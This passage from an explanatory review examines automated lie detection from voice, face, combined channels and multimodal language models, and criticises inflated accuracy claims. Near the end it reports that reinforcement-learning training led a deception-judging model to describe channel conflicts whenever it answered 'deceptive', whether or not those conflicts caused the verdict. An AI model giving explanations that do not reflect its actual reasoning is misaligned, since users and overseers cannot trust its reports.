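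A fairer way to use individual differences is to compare people with their own honest speech. Interrogators often begin with neutral questions for this reason. Each Columbia participant spent three or four minutes before the lying game truthfully answering questions such as what they liked about living in New York. Levitan subtracted each speaker's average features in this session from their features in the interview, and gave the classifier both the original and the adjusted features. Accuracy from the voice on whole exchanges rose from 58.1% to 58.7%, but the improvement was not significant.

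### Where the machine's lead came from

Levitan's best speaker-independent classifier was 69.8% accurate, well ahead of the interviewers, but it used only words and grammar. Adding the voice features lowered its accuracy to 69.4%.

Some of that lead may have come from facts about the participants. About 80% of them had parents who had not divorced, so those who lied usually had to claim a divorce, and "yes" was a good sign of a lie. Interviewers could guess this, and both they and the classifier did well on the question. The interviewers did less well on "Have you ever broken a bone?", with an F1 of 52 compared with the classifier's 73. Three quarters of participants had never broken one. Levitan suggests that the interviewers' intuition about broken bones was wrong, while the classifier could learn the real pattern from its training data. That knowledge would be of little use with different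 questions.

The classifier may also have benefited from the interviewers' follow-up questions. Interviewers asked more of them when they ended up disbelieving an answer, so their suspicion helped lengthen some exchanges. The exchanges the classifier judged deceptive lasted 49 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for those it judged true. A classifier applied to a monologue would not have this help.

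People and the classifier tended to do well on the same questions, but not on the same speakers. The correlation between their scores was 0.69 across questions and −0.02 across speakers. In principle, a person and a classifier might do better together, if the person could tell when to trust the classifier.

Tutul, Chaspari and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration for the Detection of Deceptive Speech*, built two classifiers, deliberately making one better than the other. Both were built from the answers of the corpus's native English speakers, using five measures of wording plus maximum pitch and loudness. Even with the measures of wording, the better classifier was right only 58% of the time on test data, and the worse one 49%. Then 37 people listened to 40 answers, saw one classifier's prediction and a chart explaining it, and decided for themselves whether each answer was deceptive.

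The better classifier was right on 25 of the 40 answers and the worse one on 18, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted their classifier or how often they agreed with it. Nobody told them whether their decisions were correct, so they had little chance to notice the classifier's mistakes. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but it gives no reason to expect users to recognise a poor voice classifier and ignore it.

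### From designed features to raw audio

In 2016, the annual speech conference Interspeech included deception in its competition on judging speakers' states and traits from speech. Entrants all used the Deceptive Speech Database and tried to beat the organisers' baseline score. The Columbia group beat it with a system that combined voice measurements with words, grammar, timing and patterns in the sequence of speech sounds. The shared test made systems easier to compare, but a combined system's score doesn't show how much the voice contributed.

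Like most systems of the time, this one relied on features that people had designed. Researchers may have designed the wrong ones, and a summary such as the average pitch can hide a brief change in the middle of an answer. To avoid losing such changes, Mendels and colleagues gave a neural network the MFCCs frame by frame, in order. It reached an F1 of 54.64, well below the 62.71 of their network that used summaries. The frame-by-frame network performed poorly even on its training data, and making it larger didn't help. Because it failed to learn, the experiment leaves open whether the sequence contains useful information.

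Newer systems can start from the air-pressure readings themselves. One widely used model, wav2vec 2.0, first learns about speech in general by working out hidden stretches of unlabelled recordings from the sound around them. *Wav2DF-TSL* (2025), a paper on detecting fake audio, describes the model's two parts. The first turns every 320 readings into a list of numbers, which makes 50 lists per second at 16,000 readings per second. The second adjusts each list based on the whole recording. Researchers can then train a classifier on the output with a much smaller set of labelled examples.

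The model is attractive for lie detection because labelled lies are scarce. One version learned from 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, about 3,600 times as much as the Columbia corpus contains. That training covers speech in general, so the model still has to learn what lying sounds like from the small labelled set. Its output also carries information about who is speaking. Levitan's neural network scored 14 points higher on speakers who were also in its training data, so a more powerful model needs testing on new speakers at least as much as a random forest does.

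Recent competitions mostly combine the voice with video. *SVC 2025* (2025) describes a contest in audio-visual deception detection in which 21 teams submitted final results. *SVC 2026* (2026) presents the starter system for the following year's contest, which combines facial features with either spectral features from openSMILE or the output of wav2vec. Because the contests rank complete systems, a high rank could depend more on the face than on the voice, and the scores can't show whether using raw audio has improved on the 58% from Levitan's designed features.

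*What the Waveform Knows* (2026), a paper about speech-analysis software, argues that "no system should generate a deception score from speech features alone". It cites earlier research, in which no acoustic feature has reliably indicated lying across settings, and the risk of misjudging people whose language, dialect or physiology gives them unusual pitch or pauses. Levitan's results are consistent with that research. Her classifiers' 58% accuracy across 8,092 exchanges was above chance, so they detected something in the voice, but they would still have been wrong about four answers in ten. Her training and test speakers also answered the same questions in the same booth, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would work in other settings.

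### Voice stress analysers

Companies sold voice stress analysers as lie detectors long before these classifiers existed. They claimed that the devices could detect a vocal tremor too low in frequency for people to hear. According to the theory, the tremor is present in relaxed speech and weakens under stress, so its absence indicates that the speaker is lying.

The theory is correct only if the tremor exists in the voice, stress suppresses it, and lying causes more stress than telling the truth does in the same situation. Levitan considers voice stress analysis discredited. She writes that researchers have not confirmed that the tremor exists, and that the connection between stress and lying is unclear. She adds that the technology has not been effective at detecting deception, citing a 1982 paper by Horvath.

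The third requirement would be a problem even for a device that measured stress perfectly, because truth tellers are often under stress too. A classifier trained on labelled lies at least doesn't have to assume that stress means deception. Its makers can look for any difference between true and false answers, then test whether it holds for new speakers. In the Columbia recordings, jitter and shimmer, which also measure small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds, did not reliably separate lies from truths. These measures differ from the tremor that the sellers described, but the result doesn't support the idea that lying clearly affects the steadiness of the voice.

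## Classifiers that use the face

A face classifier works much like a voice classifier, but video contains far more data than sound. Ordinary video has 25 or 30 frames a second, each with hundreds of thousands of pixels. Many of those pixels show hair, clothes and background, so the software first has to find the few movements that might help detect deception.

### From video to verdict

Most researchers describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It breaks any expression into action units, each the visible effect of particular muscles. AU12 pulls the lip corners up in a smile, and AU4 pulls the eyebrows down and together. Trained people can code action units by eye, but the work is slow, and coders find it hard to agree on movements of moderate strength.

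A free program called OpenFace now does this automatically. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear*, used it on clips from a game show. For each frame, the program:

1. finds the face and ignores the rest of the picture;
2. places 68 landmarks on it, at points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips;
3. estimates which of 18 action units are present, and how strong each one is on a scale from 0 to 5.

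It can also estimate where the person is looking. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second becomes 300 rows of numbers. The numbers are estimates, and some movements are hard to separate. When AU4 occurs with AU1, which raises the inner eyebrows, the brows slant in a way that neither movement produces alone. Talking also moves the lips and jaw, whether or not the speaker is lying.

Researchers then have to decide how to handle changes in the face over time. The simplest method is to average each action unit over the whole clip and give the averages to a standard classifier, often a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between lies and truths. Other models process the frames in order and keep some information from earlier ones. Some models skip action units and learn features directly from the pixels, which usually takes more data.

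### Micro-expressions

The choice between averages and sequences matters most for micro-expressions, the brief facial expressions that leakage theory predicts when someone tries to hide a feeling. Shen and colleagues say they last 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, while others accept durations up to half a second.

Averaging facial movements over a whole answer almost erases micro-expressions. Suppose a speaker's lips stretch in fear for a fifth of a second, at an intensity of 3 on a five-point scale. At 30 frames per second, the expression fills six of the 3,600 frames in a two-minute answer, so it raises the average by only 6 × 3 / 3,600 = 0.005. A slightly broader smile would have a much larger effect. To use micro-expressions, a classifier needs features that preserve short events, such as a count of movements lasting less than half a second. The shortest micro-expressions may appear in only one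 frame of ordinary video.

*Detection of simple and complex deceits through facial micro-expressions* (Silla, 2022) describes an early system, a 2012 program by Owayjan and colleagues, that relied entirely on micro-expressions. It treated expressions lasting fewer than five frames, at 25 frames a second, as signs of lying. Its reported accuracy was 85%, but the test involved only four people. The rule also works only if liars produce micro-expressions and honest people don't.

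The evidence for that assumption is poor. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues, members of political groups could take a $100 cheque made out to a rival group and then lie about it to an interviewer. Getting caught cost their own group money and benefited the rival. Judging the 132 participants by whether they showed signs of fear, distress, contempt or disgust correctly classified 72% of them as liars or truth tellers. About half of the liars' expressions of these emotions were micro-expressions, lasting half a second or less. But truth tellers who showed these emotions had micro-expressions just as often, so the brevity of the expressions did not help to identify liars.

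Ekman himself warned against reading too much into a flash of fear, because an innocent person may fear not being believed. He called the mistake Othello's error, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's fear as proof that she has betrayed him. Ekman recommended treating a micro-expression as a reason to ask more questions. According to Silla, Ekman observed micro-expressions in only about half of the people who lied in his experiments, so even software that spotted every one would miss many liars.

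Teaching people to see micro-expressions doesn't seem to help them catch lies either. Jordan and colleagues gave participants a training course developed by Ekman, and 72% of them reached its target of recognising 80% of micro-expressions. Their accuracy at detecting lies was still slightly below 50%, no better than people without the training. Vrij and colleagues class the use of micro-expressions as pseudoscience. In *Lie Detection and Nonverbal Behaviour*, Vrij and Fisher (2025) conclude that nonverbal lie detection has weaker empirical support than verbal lie detection.

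Supporters reply that laboratory lies are too trivial to cause strong emotion. Shen and colleagues therefore studied *The Moment of Truth*, a television show with a top prize of $500,000. Contestants took a polygraph test before the show, then answered some of the same personal questions in front of an audience. An answer that the polygraph classed as a lie ended the game. The researchers compared the truthful and deceptive answers of 16 contestants, focusing on action units associated with fear.

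One of these, a sideways stretch of the lips, lasted a median of 267 milliseconds in lies and 400 in truths. About a third of the stretches in lies lasted 200 milliseconds or less, compared with about a fifth in truths. But the contestants told the truth for much longer than they lied, so 145 of the 161 very short stretches came from honest answers, and treating each one as a sign of lying would have been wrong about 90% of the time.

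The researchers trained classifiers on 12 contestants and tested them on the other four. The best classified about 87% of the test frames correctly, but calling every frame truthful would have scored about 94%, because that share of the frames came from truthful answers. Its kappa was 0.08, barely above chance. The 87% therefore doesn't show that the classifier did better than the 30 students who averaged 50% on similar clips from the show. The labels are also a problem because they came from a polygraph, which responds to arousal. A classifier that looks for fear might do the same, so it could match the polygraph even when both are wrong about a frightened contestant who was telling the truth.

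### The holiday interviews

*Detecting deception through facial expressions in a dataset of videotaped interviews* (Monaro, Maldera and colleagues, 2022) directly compares people with face classifiers. *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues, 2025) uses the same recordings and describes how they were made. The 62 interviewees were Italians in their twenties; 32 described a real holiday from the previous 12 to 18 months, and 30 made one up. They talked freely for about two minutes, then answered questions they couldn't have prepared for, such as whether anything had forced them to change their plans. These questions were meant to make lying take more effort.

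The best method combined OpenFace's action units with a support vector machine. Its AUC was 0.72 for the free accounts and 0.78 for the answers to unexpected questions. Human judges were right 57% of the time. More complex models did no better. On the unexpected questions, one that processed the action units in sequence reached 0.72, and one that learned directly from the video reached 0.75. A simple model may have been the safer choice because the dataset included only 62 people.

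It is tempting to compare 0.78 with 57%, but accuracy depends on where a judge sets the cut-off, and AUC doesn't. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, with equal numbers of lies and truths, the highest accuracy that a given AUC allows follows from

z(best accuracy) = z(AUC) / √2

where z again converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The formula gives rough equivalents for both sides of the comparison:

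| | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, free accounts | 0.72 | about 66% (estimate) |
| Classifier, unexpected questions | 0.78 | about 71% (estimate) |
| Human judges | about 0.60 (estimate) | 57% |

The classifier is still more accurate than the human judges, but by 9 to 14 percentage points instead of the 21 that the original figures seem to show. Even this range may overstate the difference, because the classifier's estimated accuracy assumes an ideal cut-off. If the human judges had a truth bias, their AUC would also be somewhat higher than 0.60.

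The sample was also small, at 62 interviewees, so each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.12. The classifier's lead on the unexpected questions is probably real, but its lead on the free accounts and the improvement from 0.72 to 0.78 could both be due to chance. Monaro and colleagues point out that every classifier they tried did better on the unexpected questions, which gives some support to the idea that mental load makes lies more visible. But all the classifiers judged the same people, so chance differences in that sample could have improved all their results.

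The transcripts don't show the same pattern. When Loconte and colleagues trained classifiers on the words alone, the best model did slightly better on the free accounts than on the unexpected questions. The best model using the whole transcript was 77% accurate, so the words may have been at least as useful as the faces for detecting lies.

Silla, supervised by members of the same team, tried to repeat the success with a phone game. The 95 players described pictures to an opponent, choosing each time whether to lie. The researchers extracted 17 action units with OpenFace and tested their classifiers on people who weren't in the training data. The classifiers performed at about chance level.

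The clips averaged less than nine seconds, and changing one small detail of a picture counted as a lie. Players also had little reason to feel afraid or mentally strained. These conditions may explain the failure, so it doesn't disprove the holiday result, but it suggests that a face classifier needs more than a few seconds of a casual lie.

### Electrodes on the cheek and brow

Faces may reveal lies through movements too small for a camera to detect. Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Lie to my face* by recording the electrical activity of facial muscles, which electrodes can detect even when the face doesn't visibly move. They stuck eight soft electrodes to the right side of each participant's face, five over the cheek muscle used in smiling and three over the brow muscle used in frowning.

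Participants sat face to face in pairs. The sender heard one of two short Hebrew words, meaning "line" and "tree", through an earphone, then either repeated it or said the other word. The receiver pressed a key to show whether they believed it. Each participant was the sender for 80 rounds without any reward for success, then for 80 rounds with money at stake, and was the receiver for as many rounds. Nobody learned whether their judgments were correct. The analysis covered 40 people.

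Receivers caught 48.5% of the lies, which is no better than guessing. The classifiers averaged 73%, with or without money at stake. However, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each sender, using that person's own labelled lies and truths. The receivers didn't have these examples, and a border officer wouldn't have dozens of labelled lies from each traveller.

The 73% also depends on how the researchers selected time windows, because it averages the results from each person's single best window. They examined three one-second periods: after the sender heard the word, after the sender began speaking, and before the receiver answered. Within each period, they tried every possible starting point and length in steps of 10 milliseconds, or about 5,000 windows. Across three periods and two muscles, that comes to about 30,000 windows per person.

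Picking the best result from so many attempts inflates the score. With 80 rounds to classify, a useless classifier's accuracy would typically vary by five or six points around 50%, and the best of 100 unrelated windows would score about 64% by luck. The 30,000 real windows overlapped, so they weren't independent, but 73% still overestimates how well a window chosen in advance would do.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. Shuster and colleagues repeated the search 1,000 times with the "lie" and "truth" labels randomly shuffled, and compared the real results with the best ones from the shuffled data. They reported a genuine signal in all 40 people. Senders who were good at fooling the receivers were also harder for the classifiers to catch, so people and classifiers may have picked up some of the same signs.

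In each half of the experiment, the senders fell into two groups of about equal size, one with more of the signal in the cheek and the other with more in the brow. This difference would help explain why universal rules about liars' faces work so badly. A classifier trained on both groups together could miss a sign that was reliable in only one.

Even a classifier trained on one person's lies might miss that person's later ones. Some senders switched from cheek to brow, or the other way round, between the first and second halves of the session. The rounds with money always came second, so the experiment can't show whether money or practice caused the switch.

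### Faked pain

Computers most clearly outperform people at a related task, telling real pain from faked pain. In a 2014 experiment by Marian Bartlett and colleagues, volunteers either held a hand in ice water or pretended to be in pain. University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014) reports that 205 observers could not tell the two apart. Training raised their accuracy only to 55%, while a computer system was right 85% of the time.

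The system tracked 20 action units and measured how each one changed over time, including the gaps between movements. The timing was essential because people who fake pain use the same muscles as people who feel it. According to Mueller, in *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People*, no single muscle revealed the fakers. The best clue was the mouth, which opened too regularly and with too little variation when the pain was fake, a pattern that averaging over the clip would have hidden. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes another ice-water study, with 26 participants, in which a classifier scored 88% and people scored 49%.

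Faking an expression is different from lying in speech, though these results are often cited as evidence that computers can detect lies. A person faking pain has to move their face on purpose, and the movement is the deception. The signals for deliberate and spontaneous expressions start in different areas of the brain and travel through different motor pathways, so there is a good reason for their timing to differ. When someone lies about a holiday, the deception is in the words. The liar may not fake any expression, and an honest person may put on a polite smile.

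The pain task is also more controlled than a test of spoken lies, because everyone tries to show the same thing and the researchers know for certain whose hand is in ice water. A classifier for spoken lies has to handle different stories and emotions, as well as the constant mouth movements of speech. The 85% accuracy shows that software can detect timing patterns that people miss. That result would apply to an interview only if the liar were also faking an emotion and the software had been trained on genuine examples of it.

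### From early scores to larger datasets

For years, high scores on small datasets made facial lie detection look more advanced than it was. Constâncio and colleagues found that 32 of the 81 machine-learning papers in their 2023 review used facial expressions or related features, with reported accuracy as high as 97%. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises one study of remote job interviews, which reported high accuracy from facial movements, eye movements and pulse in only four participants. The researchers who ran the interview study took this as evidence that these signals reveal deception, though the signals can easily differ between four people for other reasons.

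Average accuracy across the field is lower. In 28 studies of automatic lie detection from the face, it ranged from about 62% to 73%, depending on the type of classifier. The average dataset contained 52 people. Many of the researchers gave little theoretical justification for the facial features they chose, and they generally didn't publish the counts of each kind of error that a meta-analysis would need. The averages are therefore not a reliable estimate of what the technology can do.

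Larger datasets have since made the task look harder. *GenLie* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a new video-only system against nine earlier methods. The system takes 128 frames from each clip and passes them through a large network already trained to analyse video in general. To stop the system from memorising faces, the researchers added a second classifier, trained to identify the speaker, and trained the main model to make that classifier fail.

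On the small collection of courtroom clips, the system had an AUC of 0.99. On two much larger Chinese datasets, it did far worse:

| | MDPE | SEUMLD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 193 | 76 |
| Clips | 4,632 | 3,224 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy from calling every clip truthful | 60.0% | 65.5% |

These were the best AUCs of the ten methods. The others ranged from 0.48 to 0.59 on MDPE and from 0.50 to 0.57 on SEUMLD. On SEUMLD, the new system's accuracy was slightly below what it would have scored by labeling everyone truthful. Zhang and colleagues describe SEUMLD as a high-stakes dataset and MDPE as a lower-stakes one, yet the AUCs are almost identical. This does not fit well with the idea that faces become much easier to read when liars have more to lose, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

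The researchers also tried several ways of choosing the 128 frames. On MDPE, picking frames with brief movements resembling micro-expressions gave an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.60 for frames spaced evenly through the clip. On SEUMLD, the figures were 0.57 and 0.59. Evenly spaced frames would miss most micro-expressions in a long clip, so whatever the system detected was probably slower.

By the same conversion, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to about 57% accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths, which is what Monaro's human judges scored. That AUC is also close to the 0.57 estimated for people in general from Bond and DePaulo's data. Nobody in the *GenLie* study judged the same clips, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives no sign that the best recent face-only system would beat an ordinary observer by much.

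## Why one channel is often near chance, and what combining channels adds

In the largest datasets, classifiers that used only the voice or only the face were right about 57% or 58% of the time on an even mix of lies and truths. Even good software could score this low if lies and truths differ only slightly on each cue, because the size of that difference limits how well any judge, human or machine, can do. The same arithmetic shows how much a second channel could add.

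### The limit set by weak cues

Suppose the peak pitch of true answers follows a bell curve, and that of false answers follows an identical curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. The best rule is to call an answer a lie if its pitch is above the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is d/2 standard deviations above the average truth and d/2 below the average lie, so the rule is right equally often for both:

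best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Φ, the reverse of z, converts a position on a bell curve into the share of cases below it. A cue with a d of 0.10, the median in the meta-analysis of cues, allows only 52% accuracy. A d of 0.2 allows 54%, and a d of 0.5 allows 60%. Reaching 80% with one cue would require a d of about 1.7. A better algorithm can't raise these figures, because they depend entirely on how much the behaviour of liars and truth tellers overlaps.

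Classifiers can do better by adding cues together. Take ten cues that each have a d of 0.2 and vary independently. Their sum differs between lies and truths by 10 × 0.2 = 2. Much of the random variation cancels out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √10, or about 3.2. The sum therefore has a d of 0.63, which allows 62% accuracy. When cues differ in strength and the classifier gives each its ideal weight, the combined difference is:

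D = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

Because of the squares, weak cues count for very little. It takes 25 cues of 0.1 to match a single cue of 0.5.

Cues from one voice or one face are rarely independent. Someone who speaks loudly often speaks at a higher pitch too, and this shared variation doesn't cancel out when a classifier adds the two measures. If every pair of cues has the same correlation r, among lies and among truths, then k equally strong cues combine as:

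D = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

The table shows the best possible accuracy.

| Number of cues | d = 0.1, independent | d = 0.2, independent | d = 0.2, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 56% | 62% | 57% |
| 30 | 61% | 71% | 57% |
| 100 | 69% | 84% | 57% |

In the last column, 100 cues are hardly better than 10. Thousands of measurements of one voice may therefore contain little more evidence of lying than a few. A second channel could help because its errors may be less correlated with those of the first.

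Correlation between measurements sometimes helps. A person's pitch during small talk doesn't show whether their later answers are lies, but it predicts their usual pitch in those answers. Adjusting for it removes some of the variation between speakers and raises the cue's strength from d to d / √(1 − r²). With a correlation (r) of 0.8, a d of 0.2 becomes 0.33, and the limit on accuracy rises from 54% to 57%. Comparing people with their own honest speech works on the same principle, although Levitan gained only 0.6 points that way.

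Lying can also affect individuals more strongly than the average suggests. Suppose it raises pitch by half a standard deviation in 70% of people and lowers it by the same amount in the rest. The average difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so one rule for everybody is right 54% of the time, while a judge who knew each person's direction would be right 60% of the time. If the two groups were the same size, the average difference would be zero. The best single cut-off would then be right only about 51.5% of the time, and a rule that flagged both unusually high and unusually low pitch would be right about 53% of the time. To do better, a classifier needs labelled lies from the person it is judging, or another feature that shows which group they belong to.

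All these limits assume that the classifier already knows the right weights. In practice it estimates them from training examples, and the estimates contain noise. For a simple classifier with p independent features and n training examples, half of them lies, accuracy on new cases is roughly:

Φ(D² / (2 × √(D² + 4p/n)))

With the ten cues of effect size 0.2, accuracy can reach at most 62%. Training on 100 examples gives about 59%, and training on 22, the number of conversations in the Stockholm experiment, gives about 55%. When the ten useful cues are mixed with 374 useless features, accuracy falls to about 56% even with 1,000 examples. A new channel can add useless features along with useful cues, so in a small dataset it can lower accuracy overall.

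### Three ways to combine channels

In early fusion, the channels meet before classification:

1. Software summarises the voice in a list of numbers, such as the 384 openSMILE features, and the face in another, such as the average strength of 17 action units.
2. It joins the lists into one row of 401 numbers.
3. A single classifier learns from the complete rows.

The classifier can learn combinations, for instance that a smile matters only when pitch is high. But the averages don't preserve timing, so the classifier can't learn that the smile came too late. A long list of features from one channel can also outweigh a short list from another, and every extra feature makes the weights harder to estimate. Zang, Chowdhury and Stent used about 6,000 features for each of 365 statements in *Would I Lie To You*.

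Late fusion trains one classifier on the voice and another on the face, then combines their estimates of the probability that a clip is a lie. Suppose the voice classifier estimates 40% and the face classifier 70%. A simple vote would be a tie. Multiplying the odds also takes into account the size of each estimate: 40/60 × 70/30 = 1.56, which corresponds to a 61% chance of a lie. This method loses none of the information in the two estimates if lies and truths are equally common, both estimates are accurate, and the channels' errors are independent.

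Late fusion suits small datasets because the final step has few weights to learn, or none. It also works when the face is out of shot. Researchers who train the final step need to use clips that the separate classifiers haven't seen, or that step will give too much weight to whichever classifier has memorised its training data. Late fusion can't detect clues in the relationship between channels, such as a cheerful voice with a frightened face.

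Joint fusion aims to capture that relationship. Neural networks turn the sound and the video into sequences, another network relates the two, and training adjusts much or all of the system together. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-attention, which calculates which moments in one channel are most relevant to each moment in the other and mixes in information from them. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) joins the two sequences end to end and compresses them into a fixed number of summaries. The system scores each summary partly by how far the voice and face features diverge at the moments that summary covers, and discards the lowest-scoring ones. This scoring assumes that mismatched channels are suspicious, although honest people can show mismatches too.

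Joint fusion keeps the most information but needs the most data. Zang and colleagues tried a general-purpose network with 250 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They failed to adapt a ready-made version to their 365 statements, so they first trained a network of this type on 1,440 recordings of actors expressing emotions. It was still only 52% accurate.

Small datasets also make joint systems more likely to rely on whichever channel is easiest to learn. Huang and colleagues tracked their network during training and found that the visual part received larger corrections than the audio part. They added a training penalty that pushed each channel's own prediction towards that of the combined system. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points on three datasets.

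### Comparing channels on the same recordings

The best way to test whether combining channels helps is to score each channel, and then the combination, on the same recordings. Columbia researchers did this in *Multimodal Deception Detection using Automatically Extracted Acoustic, Visual, and Lexical Features* (Zhang, Levitan and Hirschberg, 2020), using *Box of Lies*, a game on an American talk show in which a celebrity describes an object hidden in a box, truthfully or not, and an opponent guesses whether the description is true. The speech recognition software they used got nearly half the words wrong because of laughter, applause and people talking over each other, but its transcripts worked almost as well as human ones for detecting deception.

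With lies and truths balanced, the classifier was right on 63% of utterances from the voice, 63% from the words and 67% from the face. Voice and face together reached 68%, and all three channels reached 73%. Julia Hirschberg, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM in *Detecting Deception* that some people give clues in one channel but not in another. The scores fit that explanation, because the formula for combining cues would predict 74% if the three channels were completely independent.

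*Hidden in Plain Sight* makes the same comparison for the courtroom clips and for the Miami recordings, in which people described someone they liked or disliked. The researchers trained several networks on each collection, and the table shows the results of one that processes features in sequence. It also includes the *Box of Lies* scores and Levitan's scores for the Columbia interviews. The last column estimates what combining the channels would achieve if they were independent and ideally weighted.

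| Recordings | Words | Voice | Video | All available channels | Estimate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Box of Lies* | 63% | 63% | 67% | 73% | 74% |
| Courtroom clips | 69% | 68% | 75% | 77% | 84% |
| Miami recordings | 66% | 62% | 55% | 62% | 70% |
| Columbia interviews | 70% | 58% | – | 69% | 71% |

Combining channels raised scores in the first two collections and lowered them in the other two. In the Miami recordings, adding voice and video to the words lowered the score by almost four points. The network had only 240 of the 320 clips to learn from in each round, and the extra features seem to have added more noise than useful information. Because a weak channel adds little to a strong one, Levitan's voice features could have raised her score from words by only about a point, even under ideal conditions.

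*Hidden in Plain Sight* attributes the strong video scores on the courtroom data to unrehearsed lies, and the weak ones on the Miami data to speakers who could prepare and control their expressions. But the software encoded whole video frames, so the courtroom scores could also reflect clothes, rooms or camera angles.

The *Box of Lies* players guessed right in 57% of 68 rounds, about the same rate as the Columbia interviewers. Always giving the more common answer would have done as well, because 39 of the rounds had the same label. The classifier was right in 72% of rounds when it took a majority vote over the utterances in each one. That lead may be inflated, because the researchers don't mention keeping speakers or rounds together when they divided the data. The training set may therefore have included other utterances from the round the classifier was judging, which would have given it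 help the players didn't have.

The British panel show *Would I Lie to You?* produced even higher scores, which are harder to believe. A contestant reads out a surprising statement about themselves, and the opposing team questions them for several minutes, then guesses whether it is true. Zang and colleagues found that 55.9% of 999 guesses were right, although their final comparison lists the human score as 62%. The two team captains were each right about 59% of the time and didn't clearly improve over 14 seasons, even though they learned the answer after every round.

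The classifiers had only the few seconds in which the contestant read the card. Seven standard classifiers were between 50% and 71% accurate with voice and words together, and between 41% and 63% with the face. An eighth, a network designed for sequences, was 96% accurate with either set of features, but its accuracy fell to 86% when all the features were combined by early fusion. Two independent channels that were each 96% accurate should together have given more than 99%.

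The inputs raise further doubts. The facial features came from a face-recognition network called OpenFace, which describes what a face looks like and is separate from the action-unit program of the same name. The researchers averaged the network's output over the clip, which left almost no information about movement. The voice features included the length of the whole round, including the questioning, so the classifier had information from after the clip ended. The researchers kept speakers separate, so memorised faces don't explain the 96%, and the cause is unclear. Until someone reproduces that result, the scores of the other seven classifiers are a more credible guide.

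### General-purpose AI models as judges

General-purpose multimodal language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, accept images or sound as well as text, so a researcher can give one a recording and ask whether the speaker is lying. The shortage of labelled lies is less of an obstacle here because the model needs no training for the task. Unlike a classifier for pitch or action units, it can also assess whether a story is plausible.

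David Markowitz and Tim Levine tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in 12 experiments with more than 19,000 "AI participants", each with its own invented identity (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). Since one model produced all the answers, this was more like questioning one judge many times than questioning 19,000 judges.

In one experiment, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it would be right 53% of the time on an even mix of the two. Its d′, which measures skill separately from bias, works out at 0.21, almost the same as the 0.24 for people in Bond and DePaulo's data. But the model was biased towards judging statements to be lies, while people were biased towards judging them to be true. On the same even mix, it would call 83% of statements lies, compared with about 44% for people.

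The model's bias changed with the material. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* gives the model's best accuracy as 57.7%, for statements about feelings towards friends, where it classified 71.7% of statements as true. In interviews about cheating, it classified more than three quarters of people as liars. It did worst on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* reports that its accuracy on those interviews was below chance, and only 15.9% when the share of lies was realistic. Most people in a realistic mix are honest, so a model that labels nearly everyone a liar will misclassify most of them.

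Other models judge too many statements to be truthful, so one model's bias does not predict another's. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) collected 4,800 judgments from eight language models and found that they judged statements truthful more often than people do. Models that work through a problem before answering did this less than the rest, but several advanced ones, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, still recognised truths well and lies poorly.

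Gemini 1.5 Flash was already old when the results appeared. Researchers have since tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and others, but by December 2026 Google's leading model was Gemini 4 and OpenAI's was GPT-6.2 Astra. The published scores may not apply to these latest models.

The newer models in the published tests were not clearly better. *ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on four datasets, using the same instructions. DOLOS is another set of game-show clips, and MDPE is one of the large Chinese datasets used to test face classifiers. The last row shows the researchers' own model, trained on lies.

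| Accuracy | DOLOS | MDPE | Courtroom clips | *Box of Lies* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 56.5% | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 53.3% | 54.2% | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GLM-4.6v | 60.2% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| ThinkDeception | 76.8% | 77.6% | 71.2% | 69.4% |

About 60% of MDPE's clips are truthful, so always answering "truthful" would beat all three general-purpose models there. In the full *Box of Lies* collection, 82% of utterances are lies. Unless Song and colleagues balanced their test set, even their trained model did worse than always answering "lie" would have.

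Even so, training made a large difference. ThinkDeception's starting point, the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged 49% accuracy. That rose to 58% after the model learned from worked examples of reasoning about clips, and to 74% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and well-formed explanations.

The model's explanations are weaker evidence than its scores. Training rewarded the model for describing a conflict between words, voice and face when the clip was a lie, and penalized it for describing one when the clip was true. Training therefore favored reporting a conflict whenever the model was going to answer "deceptive", whether or not a conflict had led to that answer.

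### What the models draw from words, and what from voice and face

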